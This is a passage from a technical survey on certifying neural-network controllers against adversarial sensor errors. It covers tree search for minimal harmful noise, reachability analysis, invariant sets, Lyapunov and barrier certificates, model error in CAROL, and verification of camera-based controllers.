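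Li and colleagues also found that training with some risk aversion raises the certified bounds, even on the ordinary average return. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the bounds rose as β in training went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. Cartpole and a machine maintenance problem showed the same pattern. Each curve seems to come from a single trained policy, so chance may explain some of the differences, but the agreement across three tasks makes that less likely.

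The maintenance problem suggests a reason. A machine wears out at random, and repairing it costs 2 before a breakdown and 5 after. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold. A risk-averse policy has a lower threshold, so it still repairs a badly worn machine when the wear reading is somewhat too low. A policy that is too risk-averse repairs the machine so early that the cost outweighs the benefit.

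The advantage was greatest at large budgets, where the certificates are also weakest. On Lunar Lander, σ was 0.05 and the budgets went up to 1, or 20 standard deviations. Even a budget of 0.25 can reduce an event's guaranteed probability from 99.9% to 3%. At such budgets, the bound depends almost entirely on the worst clean episodes, which are the ones risk-averse training improves. The total-variation method also requires knowing the lowest possible return. If an engineer uses the lowest return in the sample instead, the certificate doesn't account for worse episodes outside the sample.

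For a safety specification, applying the theorem directly to the event "no violation" is simpler, because it requires neither a reward nor a choice of β.

### The price of samples and noise

An engineer estimates the probability p from sampled episodes, which must come from the environment where the agent will run. If none of 10,000 episodes contains a violation, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that p is at least 99.97%. With σ = 1 and errors of 0.1 per step, the guarantee under attack is then 97.8% over 200 steps and 61% over 1,000. These are the highest guarantees that 10,000 episodes can give, however safe the agent is.

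Kumar and colleagues' method for returns with many possible values weakens the guarantee more, because it has to estimate the probabilities for all thresholds at once. With 10,000 episodes, this adds an uncertainty of 1.4 percentage points. Even if no sampled return fell below some threshold, the upper bound on the share of episodes below it would be 1.4%. Over 200 steps, the guarantee for that threshold would be 79% instead of 97.8%.

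Guaranteeing 99% safety over 1,000 steps would require a clean failure rate of about one in 50 million. Showing this by sampling would take about 150 million episodes without a violation.

More noise reduces B/σ, but it also makes the task harder. In the 200-step example, doubling σ from 1 to 2 improves the guarantee only if the clean success rate stays above 83%. To get the same guarantee over 1,000 steps as over 200, σ must rise from 1 to 2.24 with no loss of clean performance. Training with noise helps, and a policy with memory can average out some of the noise across steps, but how much noise an agent can tolerate still depends on the task. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Freeway agents tolerated σ = 1, more than 30 times the level that suited Pong.

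## Can every attacked trajectory be checked when the dynamics are known?

Sampled episodes can show only that a failure is unlikely. An engineer who knows the dynamics can try to prove it is impossible by checking every trajectory an attacker could cause. Nobody can simulate these trajectories one at a time, because the attacker can choose any observation in the ball at every step. Tree search makes the problem finite when the policy has a few discrete actions. Reachability analysis also handles continuous actions and many starting states, and invariant sets can give guarantees without a time limit.

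### The smallest harmful error

False observations that cause the same action have the same effect on the true state, so TASC needs only one branch per possible action to test whether a policy is safe at a given ε. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, instead compute the smallest error that can lead a policy from a given starting state to an unsafe one. Their search works as follows:

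1. At the current state, ask a network verifier whether any observation within a distance r would produce a given action. Repeat with larger and smaller r to find the least noise that produces it, and do this for every action.
2. Simulate each action and add the resulting state to a list of unexplored branches. Label each branch with the largest error needed at any step on the way to it.
3. Continue from the branch with the smallest label.
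4. Stop on reaching an unsafe state.

Suppose a car approaching a lorry decides twice whether to brake, and with correct readings it brakes both times. An error of 0.2 metres at the first decision is enough to make it hold its speed instead. It can still stop in time if it brakes at the second decision, but an error of 0.6 metres there would make it hold its speed again and crash. If it brakes at the first decision, it takes an error of 0.9 metres at the second to make it release the brakes and crash. The search first explores the run with no errors, then the branch that needs an error of 0.2 metres, which ends safely if the second reading is correct. It then explores the branch that needs an error of 0.6 metres, which ends in a crash.

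The threshold for this trajectory is therefore 0.6 metres. The certified radii along the clean run are 0.2 and 0.9 metres, so the induction guarantees safety only for errors below 0.2 metres. The search gives a higher threshold because it checks what happens after braking late once, which is harmless here.

In general, let ρ(s, a) be the least noise that makes the policy choose action a in state s. The threshold is

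D\* = min over unsafe trajectories of (max over steps t of ρ(sₜ, aₜ)).

An attacker whose errors all stay below D\* cannot produce any of the unsafe trajectories, even by planning ahead, because each one contains at least one step that needs a larger error. If the clean run is safe, D\* is never below the smallest certified radius along it, since the attacker must change at least one action on that run to make it unsafe. Per-step verification still takes most of the computation, but it only determines which actions the attacker can cause. The simulator then determines whether those actions lead to an unsafe trajectory.

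The search explores branches in order of increasing noise, so when it first reaches an unsafe state, it has already ruled out unsafe states in every less noisy trajectory. An engineer can also stop the search early, and the noise level reached so far is still a valid guarantee.

### Results on four systems

Krish and colleagues measure noise as a percentage of each sensor's range and take the largest percentage across sensors. They tested ACAS Xu, cartpole, Lunar Lander and a formation-flying task in which one aircraft must rejoin another without coming too close. For ACAS Xu, they searched backwards from collisions until they reached a state in which the system would have issued "clear of conflict" twice in a row.

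| System | Actions | Least noise found | Steps that needed noise | Where the largest error usually fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 0.63% | Over 75% in most trajectories | Near the collision |
| Formation flying | 16 | About 7% | Over 75% in most trajectories | Often at the start |
| Cartpole | 2 | 1.6% | Under half in most trajectories | Near the failure |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 0.1% | Under half in most trajectories | Often at the start |

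For ACAS Xu, 0.63% means errors of up to 385 feet in the distance to the intruder and 2.3° in its bearing and heading. In Lunar Lander, a very small error may have been enough to cause a failure because the lander started close to the edge. Its horizontal position was 0.45, and touching down beyond 0.5 counts as a failure.

In two of the four systems, the critical error often came at the start of the trajectory, when the agent was still far from danger. Certifying only the states near an obstacle would miss these early errors.

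None of the unsafe trajectories contained noise at just one step. This fits the earlier finding that persistent errors do the most damage in some closed loops. It doesn't show that a single error is harmless, because the search minimises the largest error and so selects six small errors over one big one. In Pong, changing one action was enough to lose a point.

The search also shows which sensor matters most. Krish and colleagues repeated the ACAS Xu analysis while letting the adversary change only some of the readings.

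| Readings the adversary can change | Least noise found |
|---|---|
| Distance, bearing and heading | 0.63% |
| Bearing and heading | 0.85% |
| Distance and bearing | 1.30% |
| Bearing only | 1.38% |
| Distance and heading | 2.14% |
| Heading only | 2.25% |
| Distance only | Over 10% |

Protecting the bearing alone would raise the noise an attacker needs from 0.63% to 2.14%, while protecting the distance would raise it only to 0.85%. This ranking could not have been derived from per-step radii, because it depends on where the wrong advisories take the aircraft.

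### Attacks compared with the true threshold

A known threshold can be used to grade attacks. Krish and colleagues ran three published attacks 50 times each on a cartpole policy for which the search had found a threshold of 1.6%.

| Method | Noise at first success | Noise at which every trial succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Trained adversary | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Critical-point attack | 13.2% | 18.5% |
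| Strategic attack | 14.7% | 23.9% |

The strategic attack, by Lin and colleagues, perturbs only the steps where the agent strongly prefers one action. The critical-point attack uses predictions of future states to choose a few consecutive steps. Someone who tested the policy with only these two attacks might conclude that it tolerates 13% noise, eight times the true threshold. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since both attacks are designed to perturb few steps, not to keep each error small. But they still needed about eight steps, while the tree search found failures with as few as six.

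The trained adversary came very close to the optimum, which is encouraging for tests on systems too large to search. But cartpole has only four state variables and two actions, so the result may not carry over to harder problems.

### The limits of tree search

Each threshold holds for one starting state. To find the most vulnerable one, Krish and colleagues sampled many starting states, partly with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next sample. On ACAS Xu, this typically got close to the lowest known threshold after about 110 searches, compared with more than 200 for random sampling. But it tended to settle on 0.65% and miss the 0.63% threshold, which lay in a region where the threshold changes abruptly. There may be lower thresholds that neither method found. The two aircraft also flew at fixed speeds. Bak and Tran found collisions without any error at some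 speeds, so the threshold for ACAS Xu as a whole is zero.

The horizons are also short. The cartpole runs had a limit of 15 steps, compared with 200 in a normal episode, and the Lunar Lander runs had a limit of 15 or 30 (the paper gives both). A longer horizon could lower the threshold but not raise it, because it gives the attacker more time.

As with TASC, the number of branches can grow exponentially. The search skips sequences that need more noise than the threshold, so it works best on fragile policies. It has to rule out far more branches before it finds a failure in a very robust policy.

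Continuous actions would need infinitely many branches. Krish and colleagues replaced the formation-flying policy's continuous controls with four settings each for rudder and throttle. When they replayed the harmful observations on the original policy, the aircraft came close to the collision radius but never crossed it. That is weak evidence about the original policy's safety, because the search had chosen those observation errors to attack the modified policy.

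### A lower bound on the return

Wu and colleagues use a similar tree to find the lowest return an attacker can force in a deterministic environment. They extend the certified radius to a list of radii. If ε is below the k-th radius, the smoothed policy's action must be one of its k best. Suppose the noise level σ is 1 and three actions have averaged values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first radius, calculated from the best and second-best actions, is 0.51. The second, calculated from the best and third-best, is 1.06. An attacker with ε = 0.8 can therefore cause either of the first two actions but not the third.

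The algorithm starts at ε = 0, where the guaranteed return is the clean return. It keeps a queue of all the radii at which a new action becomes possible, raises ε to the smallest of them and follows the new branches to the end of the episode. The lowest return in the tree is the guarantee until ε reaches the next radius in the queue. The result is a step function that gives the guaranteed return at each attack strength.

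On Freeway, this bound equalled the score under an actual attack over a wide range of ε. When a lower bound equals the score under an attack, that score is the worst case, apart from the small chance of error that comes with smoothing. On Pong, the bound was above zero only for weak attacks and little smoothing noise.

The radii from smoothing are cautious estimates, so the tree can include actions that no attacker could cause. The verifier that Krish and colleagues use is almost exact in each case. But smoothing works on policies that take whole screens as input, while the four systems in Krish and colleagues' work have at most eight state variables.

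### Enclosing all states at once

Reachability analysis follows sets of states instead of single ones. Clavière and colleagues applied it to ACAS Xu without observation errors, for aircraft flying at 700 and 600 feet per second that detect each other at 8,000 feet:

1. Divide the possible starting states into small boxes, each covering 80 feet of the intruder's position and 0.01 radians of its heading. This gives 198,764 boxes.
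2. For each box, compute a new box that is certain to contain every state the aircraft could reach in the next second under the current advisory.
3. Bound the network's outputs over the box to find every advisory it might issue next.
4. Continue separately with each of these advisories, for up to 20 seconds. If no box ever touches a collision state, all the starting states in the original box are safe.

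Enlarging the box by ε on each side before passing it to the network in step 3 would cover observation errors. The method also works with continuous actions, because the network's output is then another box.

With five advisories, the number of boxes could grow fivefold every second. Clavière and colleagues therefore merge neighbouring boxes with the same advisory until at most five remain, which makes the enclosure looser. If the proof fails, they cut the starting box into eight and try again, up to twice.

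After 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores, Clavière and colleagues had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The rest may or may not lead to a collision. In most of the difficult cases, the intruder approached diagonally from the front, and they could prove only about 75% of the starts from that direction safe. They suggest using the map of unproved states as a monitor that hands control to a more robust system whenever an encounter starts in one of them.

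### Why enclosures grow

A box rarely fits the true set of states exactly, and the next step's calculation includes any extra space in the box. Suppose the dynamics only rotate the state by 45° at each step. A square of possible states rotates without growing, but the smallest upright square around it is √2 times as wide. If the method draws a new upright square at every step, the enclosure is 1,024 times too wide after 20 steps.

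Boxes also lose the connection between state and action. In the system x′ = 1.05x + u with a gain of 0.5, a large x always comes with a strong correction, but an interval calculation lets x and u take their worst values independently. If x starts between −1 and 1 and the reading error is at most 0.1, the computed interval after ten steps is ±87, although the true states all lie within ±0.113.

Splitting the starting interval into 1,000 pieces shrinks the result from ±87 to about ±7.3, but even infinitely many pieces would leave ±7.2, the same loose bound that came from treating drift as extra observation error. Proofs against observation attacks therefore need methods that track how the action depends on the state. In this example, substituting the policy into the dynamics gives 0.55x and removes the problem. For a neural network, the linear bounds used in bound propagation can preserve part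 of this dependence.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) combines such bounds with branch and bound, which splits a problem only where the bounds are too loose to decide it. It allows nonlinear dynamics, a set of admissible perturbations and unsafe states that change from step to step, but its guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards instead. Let margin(s) be the distance to the nearest unsafe state, negative if s itself is unsafe. The worst margin an attacker can ever force from s satisfies

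V(s) = min{margin(s), min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of V(f(s, π(ŝ)))}.

If an algorithm applies this equation repeatedly until V stops changing, the states with V above zero are safe indefinitely. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) develops this approach for controllers that act on uncertain state estimates and allows unsafe sets of any shape. V is usually computed on a grid, which limits the approach to small systems. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 100 million points for four variables and a trillion for six.

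### Sets the system never leaves

One can also prove safety for an unlimited time without computing V. It is enough to find a set S that contains the starting states, contains no unsafe states and satisfies

f(s, π(ŝ)) ∈ S for every s in S and every ŝ in B(s).

This is a robust invariant set, like the one behind safe-action certificates, and the same induction shows that no attacked run leaves it.

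For the system with a gain of 0.5, let δ be the reading error, with |δ| ≤ 0.1. The policy applies u = −0.5(x + δ), so

x′ = 1.05x − 0.5(x + δ) = 0.55x − 0.5δ.

If |x| ≤ c, then |x′| ≤ 0.55c + 0.05, and this bound is at most c when c ≥ 1/9. The interval |x| ≤ 1/9 (about 0.111) is therefore invariant under every possible sequence of errors. No smaller symmetric interval is invariant, because a constant error of −0.1 moves x towards 1/9. Rounding 1/9 down to 0.111 makes the proof fail, because the bound on |x′| is then 0.11105, which is larger than 0.111.

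The same calculation gives a threshold like the one from tree search, but it holds for trajectories of any length. For errors up to ε, the smallest invariant interval is |x| ≤ 1.11ε. Suppose x starts near zero and |x| > 0.5 counts as unsafe. The policy then stays safe forever if ε is at most 0.45, but if ε is larger, a constant error can push |x| above 0.5.

Above some error size, there may be no suitable set. Suppose the motor can't push harder than 0.1. Once |x| exceeds 2, x grows by more than 0.1 per step and the motor can't bring it back. The interval |x| ≤ c is then invariant only if c lies between 1.11ε and 2, which is impossible for ε above 1.8.

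### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

With more variables, engineers usually describe the set using a barrier function B, which is at least zero inside the set and negative outside it. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) gives the usual conditions in continuous time. The set must lie within the safe states, every state in the set must have a permitted control, and on the boundary that control must not make B decrease. Checking B's change on the boundary is enough because a continuous trajectory must cross the boundary to leave the set. A system that moves in discrete steps can jump over the boundary from deep inside the set, so the proof has to check every state in the set.

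The conditions require only that a suitable control exist. To certify a trained policy against observation attacks, they must hold for the action the policy takes at every ŝ in the ball.

A Lyapunov function V measures something like energy. It is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that if V falls everywhere in the set where V is below some level c, every trajectory that starts in the set stays there and converges to the target. A network verifier therefore only has to check the decrease over one step.

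Persistent sensor errors weaken this conclusion. In the example, V = |x| is certain to fall only while |x| is above 1/9. The proof then shows that trajectories approach the interval |x| ≤ 1/9, but the attacker can keep x moving inside it. Approaching the interval may be enough for safety.

### Verified neural controllers

The difficult part is finding a function that passes the check. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, trained a second neural network to supply it. Their controller steers a small spacecraft towards another one and has to keep its speed below a limit that falls as the distance shrinks. The state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities. The certificate network V must satisfy three conditions:

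- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α, a number above β, in every unsafe state.
- From every state where V is at most β, V falls by at least a fixed amount d in one step, unless the spacecraft has docked.

V starts at or below β and can only fall, so it never reaches α and the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state. Since V has a lower limit, it can't fall forever, so the spacecraft must eventually dock.

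Mandal and colleagues train the controller and V together, then use a verifier to search for a state that breaks one of the conditions. When it finds one, they add nearby states to the training data and retrain, repeating until it finds none. The proof therefore applies to the retrained controller, not to the one that reinforcement learning first produced. Retraining was needed because one of the original controllers docked in all 4,000 simulated runs but kept to the speed limit in only 5% of them.

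Training V in the obvious way succeeded in only one of 25 attempts, and only for starts within one metre of the target. Fixing V's values in docked and unsafe states left the network less to learn and extended the proofs to three metres. Mandal and colleagues then chained several controllers, each of which brings the spacecraft into the region where the next one has a proof. A chain of five covered starts up to 11 metres away and took 5.7 hours to train and verify, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage.

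| System | State variables | Duration of the guarantee | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, Clavière and colleagues (2020) | 3, plus two fixed speeds | Until the aircraft separate, at most 20 seconds | 12 days for 90.3% of starts |
| Docking spacecraft, Mandal and colleagues (2024) | 4 | Until docking | 5.7 hours, including training |
| Cartpole with memory, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) | 4, plus 32 memory values | Unlimited | At most 12 seconds |

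All three proofs assume exact observations. The spacecraft's certificate might not hold under even a tiny sensor error, because it only guarantees that V falls by 10⁻⁷ per step. A false reading that slightly changes the thrust could turn such a small fall into a rise. Covering false readings requires the third condition to hold for every observation in the ball, which gives the verifier eight input variables instead of four.

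The number of variables remains the main obstacle. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that interval bounds are often useless on large regions and that exact logical solvers are hard to scale. Its method uses limits on how sharply the network can curve, so each check takes slightly more computation but covers a larger region, and fewer checks are needed. Exact solvers still work on small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used one to verify a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, a system with three state variables. The region proved stable was smaller than the region in which V decreases, so the controller probably tolerates more than the proof guarantees.

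### Controllers that see only an estimate

Many controllers use output feedback, which means they receive only some measurements and an observer (a program or a network) estimates the rest of the state. If the estimate x̂ is known to lie within some distance of the true state, proofs can treat it like an observation from a norm ball. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) gives each variable its own error limit and lets the limits depend on the state, so the ball can be small where the sensors work well.

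A controller can then keep a safety margin at least as large as the effect of the estimation error. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does this with a fallback controller. The system continually uses its state estimate to predict what would happen if the fallback took over. It permits only actions after which the predicted trajectory would stay safe by a margin and end in a region already known to be safe. The paper proves that the true state then remains safe at all future times, even though the controller has only the estimate. This guarantee applies to a controller with a safety filter that overrides the policy when necessary, and doesn't show that the policy would be safe without the filter.

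The result depends on how large the error is. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that the original safe set stays invariant for errors below a certain size. For errors between that size and a second, larger one, only an inflated set stays invariant, so the system may cross the intended boundary by a limited amount. The 2025 paper on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability notes that for some error bounds, one common type of barrier function does not exist, as with the motor that was too weak.

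Like a recurrent policy, an observer has a memory, so an invariant set has to contain pairs of true states and estimates. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included this problem for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, a system usually described by six variables. One task gave the neural controller the full state, and another added a neural observer. The verifiers had to prove the Lyapunov conditions on randomly chosen parts of the state space within 100 seconds for the full state and 200 seconds with the observer. Output feedback alone accounts only for incomplete measurements. To cover an attack that falsifies measurements, the proof needs further variables for the error at each step.

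The benchmark has since become easier to verify. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion replaces the equations of motion, so the whole closed loop consists of operations that verifiers handle well. A successful proof applies to the imitated motion, but a real drone may move differently.

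## How much does the guarantee depend on the model?

A proof about trajectories applies to a mathematical model of a system, and the real system may behave differently. Such a proof can depend on four assumptions.

| Assumption | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | A car brakes at 6 m/s² | The road is wet, and it brakes at 4 m/s² |
| Sensor map | A camera on the runway produces one of a known set of images | Snow covers the centre line |
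| Disturbance set | Every radar reading is within half a metre of the truth | The radar freezes |
| Initial states | An intruder first appears 8,000 feet away | An intruder climbs into view at 3,000 feet |

The sensor map gives the sensor's undisturbed reading in each state. For a radar, this is the distance, so an engineer only has to bound the error. For a camera, no formula gives the image from the state. An action-invariance certificate for a given image needs only the disturbance set, not the sensor map.

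### Sampling needs a model too

The smoothing theorem requires no equations for the environment, but its guarantee doesn't carry over unchanged to a real road if the clean episodes come from a simulator.

Suppose that, for every state and action, the real next-state probabilities differ from the simulator's by at most 0.1% in total variation. A real and a simulated episode can then be paired so that they stay identical for 200 steps with probability at least 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. The earlier guarantee of 97.8% from 10,000 perfect episodes falls to about 80% on the real road. Over 1,000 steps, nothing is left of the 61%. If the dynamics are deterministic, even a tiny change in friction changes the next state every time, so the total variation is 100% and this argument gives no guarantee.

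Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, estimate an agent's probability of violating a safety constraint from sampled trajectories. Their method learns which states lie between a cautious and a generous estimate of the safe region, then trains the agent further on those states. This narrowed the bounds on the violation probability from 11–41% to 9–18% on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and from 21–48% to 10–15% on cartpole. The formula for these bounds uses the numbers of trajectories and violations, the complexity of the certificate and the chosen confidence. It does not account for changes in the environment after training, which Prashant and Easwaran list among the reasons why bounds of this kind stay loose in practice.

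### Adding model error to an invariant set

An engineer can include model error in a proof by treating it as another disturbance. For the earlier system with a gain of 0.5, this gives

x′ = 0.55x − 0.5δ + w,

where δ is the reading error, at most 0.1, and w is the model error, at most 0.05. For |x| ≤ c, the earlier bound on |x′| becomes 0.55c + 0.1, so the smallest symmetric invariant interval grows from 0.111 to 0.222. A small model error has doubled it.

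If |x| > 0.5 counts as unsafe, the policy is safe as long as half the largest reading error plus the largest model error is at most 0.225. The reading error it can tolerate therefore shrinks as the model error grows, from 0.45 with a perfect model to zero at a model error of 0.225.

Knowing the form of the model error can help. If the only mistake is that the growth factor is 1.10 instead of 1.05, then w = 0.05x, which is small near zero, and the invariant interval is only 0.125.

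The bound on w must also hold throughout the invariant interval. If the engineer measured the model error only for |x| ≤ 0.2, the proof fails, because the interval extends to 0.222.

### CAROL

For a robot with many joints, nobody can do this calculation by hand, and the dynamics may be unknown. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, proposed CAROL, which learns a neural network model of the environment and certifies the policy inside it. Abstract interpretation is a method for following whole sets of values through a program. CAROL uses boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for every variable:

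1. Start with a box that contains only the initial state.
2. Enlarge the box by ε to include every observation the attacker could show.
3. Pass this larger box through the policy to get a box of possible actions.
4. Pass the boxes of states and actions through the learned model to get a box of next states and a range of rewards. Enlarge both to allow for the model's error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T steps and add up the lowest rewards.

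Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a state s that starts at 1 and a policy that sets the action a equal to the observed state. The reward is s + a, and the next state is s + a plus random noise that averages zero. Without an attack, the expected return over two steps is 2 + 4 = 6. If an attack can shift each observation by up to 0.5, the first action is at least 0.5, so the first reward and the next state before noise are both at least 1.5. The second action is then at least 1 and the second reward at least 2.5, which guarantees an expected return of at least 4. If the model's prediction of the next state could also be wrong by up to 0.1, the guarantee would fall to 3.8.

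CAROL averages this lower bound over many starting states and random events. During training, it penalises the policy if the lower bound falls short of the return without an attack by more than a chosen limit. The rollouts for this penalty last only one step, so CAROL trains on a per-step bound even though it certifies longer trajectories.

### CAROL's theorem

The theorem assumes that the model's error is at most the allowance in step 4 with probability at least 1 − q. The randomness must be Gaussian and its size must not depend on the state. Then, with probability at least 1 − α,

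R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(αN)) − (1 − (1 − q)ᵀ) · C,

where R is the expected return under the strongest attack, R̂ is the average lower bound from N rollouts and Var is the variance of those bounds.

The square-root term accounts for sampling error and is about 0.9 standard deviations with 25 rollouts and 95% confidence. The last term accounts for rollouts in which the model's error exceeds the allowance. With q = 10%, as in the experiments, the factor multiplying C is 65% over 10 steps and 88% over 20.

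The proof gives C as

C = L_r(1 + L_π) · d · [gᵀ + T(1 − g) − 1]/(1 − g)², with g = L_E · L_π.

Here d is the model's largest possible error, and L_r, L_E and L_π limit how sharply the reward, the model and the policy change with their inputs. If g is 2, the fraction is 1,013 for 10 steps and about a million for 20.

The formula for g seems to contain a mistake. It includes the current state's effect on the next state through the action but omits its direct effect. A policy that never changes its action has L_π = 0, so g = 0, which implies that past errors disappear at once. But in the system x′ = 1.05x + u, errors grow by 5% per step under such a policy. Using L_E(1 + L_π) for g would fix this step of the proof but make C larger.

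### Four simulated robots

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. They trained it with observation errors of 0.05 or 0.075 but certified it only for errors of 1/255, which are 13 to 19 times smaller. Even for these smaller errors, CAROL could not give a good certified return on Ant at 10 steps or on HalfCheetah at 20. A normal episode in these environments lasts up to 1,000 steps.

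Over short horizons, CAROL's certified returns were higher than those of MBPO, the ordinary learning method it builds on. SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO learn no model, so to compare CAROL with them, Yang and colleagues trained five separate models and certified every policy in each one. CAROL again had the best bounds. These certified values are R̂ divided by the number of steps, so they include step 4's allowance for model error but neither of the theorem's corrections.

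The allowance is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues could not measure the error over all states and actions, so they estimated the allowance from states that random policies visited. A trained robot under attack may visit very different states.

Assuming a perfect model raised the certified returns but hardly changed the overall pattern, so model error was not the main obstacle. Much of the looseness probably comes from the boxes, which lose the connection between state and action at every step.

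The table gives average returns over 100 full episodes, first without an attack and then under an attack that tries to change the action as much as possible. The attack uses the larger errors from training, so no certificate covers these results.

| Robot | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
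| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

CAROL did best under attack on Ant and HalfCheetah, and SA-PPO did best on Hopper and Walker2d. Better certified returns over a few steps therefore didn't always mean better results over a whole episode.

### Lyapunov functions with a margin

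A Lyapunov-barrier certificate can cover model error without tracking boxes of states through time. The usual proof shows that a function V falls by at least some margin m at every step. In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) require V to fall for every possible next state within a distance r of the predicted one.

The Lipschitz constant L of V is the most that V can change per unit of distance. If the real next state is within r of the prediction, V is at most Lr higher than predicted, so V still falls by at least m − Lr. The certificate therefore tolerates any r below m/L. The earlier spacecraft proof by Mandal and colleagues required V to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step. If L were 1, this argument would allow only model errors below 10⁻⁷.

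Wang and colleagues trained certificates with a limit on L and compared them with ordinary ones on an inverted pendulum and a spacecraft docking task. They also tried requiring the certificate to fall by an extra Lr during training, and training against the worst next states an attack could find. A verifier then searched for the largest r at which the stronger condition held.

| Training method | Certified error, pendulum | Certified error, docking | Docking success at an error of 0.03 | Docking success at an error of 0.05 |
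|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0094 | 41% | 34% |
| Limit on L | 0.0084 | 0.0172 | 100% | 83% |
| Larger required fall | 0.0033 | 0.0156 | 100% | 86% |
| Worst next states | 0.0078 | 0.0131 | 51% | 17% |

The success rates were measured with errors chosen to make V as high as possible at each step. With random errors of up to 0.05, every method succeeded every time, so testing only with random errors would not have revealed the ordinary controller's weakness.

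Checking the condition directly guaranteed safety under errors more than three times as large as the formula m/L allowed. For docking, m was 0.01 and L was limited to 1 in Euclidean distance. When errors are measured by the largest change in any of the four state variables, L can be up to 2, so the formula guarantees only 0.005, while direct verification proved 0.0172. The formula also needs care at the borders of the goal and unsafe regions, because Wang and colleagues fix V at −10 in goal states and 1.2 in unsafe ones, and no finite Lipschitz constant holds across such a jump.

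The method covers errors in the next state but not false observations. An action-deviation certificate could extend it to false observations by bounding how much they change the action. If that bound is η, a false observation moves the next state by at most Bη, as in the drift bound. V still falls as long as η holds at every state the proof covers and Bη plus the model error is at most r, the next-state error that the method certifies.

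### Cameras

For an image-based controller, a proof needs a description of every image the camera could produce in each state. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network to supply the images. The controller's task is to keep a small aircraft on a runway as it taxis at 5 m/s. A controller network reads an image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A simple formula converts the two estimates into a steering angle.

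The proof works as follows:

1. Collect 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from the same 200 metres of one runway, and reduce each to 8 × 16 grey pixels.
2. Train a generator, a network that produces an image from the aircraft's position and heading. Two further inputs, called latent variables, account for differences between images of the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.
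3. Connect the generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so existing verifiers can handle it.
4. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, bound the steering angle over all values of the latent variables and find every cell the aircraft could reach next.

For aircraft that start on the runway and point within 10° of straight ahead, the set of reachable states shrinks to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and then stays there. For some starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, the analysis is inconclusive about whether the aircraft ever leaves the runway.

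The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it excludes rain, skid marks and other runways unless the generator can reproduce them. The researchers also reduced the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8 after finding that the generator often produced flawed images near the limits. This was reasonable, but it means that they partly chose which images the proof covers.

Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. The distances were mostly small, but a real image will almost never match a generated one exactly, so strictly speaking the proof doesn't cover even the training images. A proof that covered a norm ball of radius r around each generated image would cover the real images too, if every real image were within r of a generated image of the same state. They leave combining the generator with such perturbations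 to future work.

### Better proofs and better generators

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) tightened the taxiing proof by analysing the generator, controller and dynamics as one network, often over several steps at once. The earlier method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs. A tighter proof doesn't make the generator more realistic, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

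They also introduced an emergency braking task, in which a car must stop before it reaches an obstacle. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends the results on this task, partly by working backwards from collisions. It divides the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

| Images and method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
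|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

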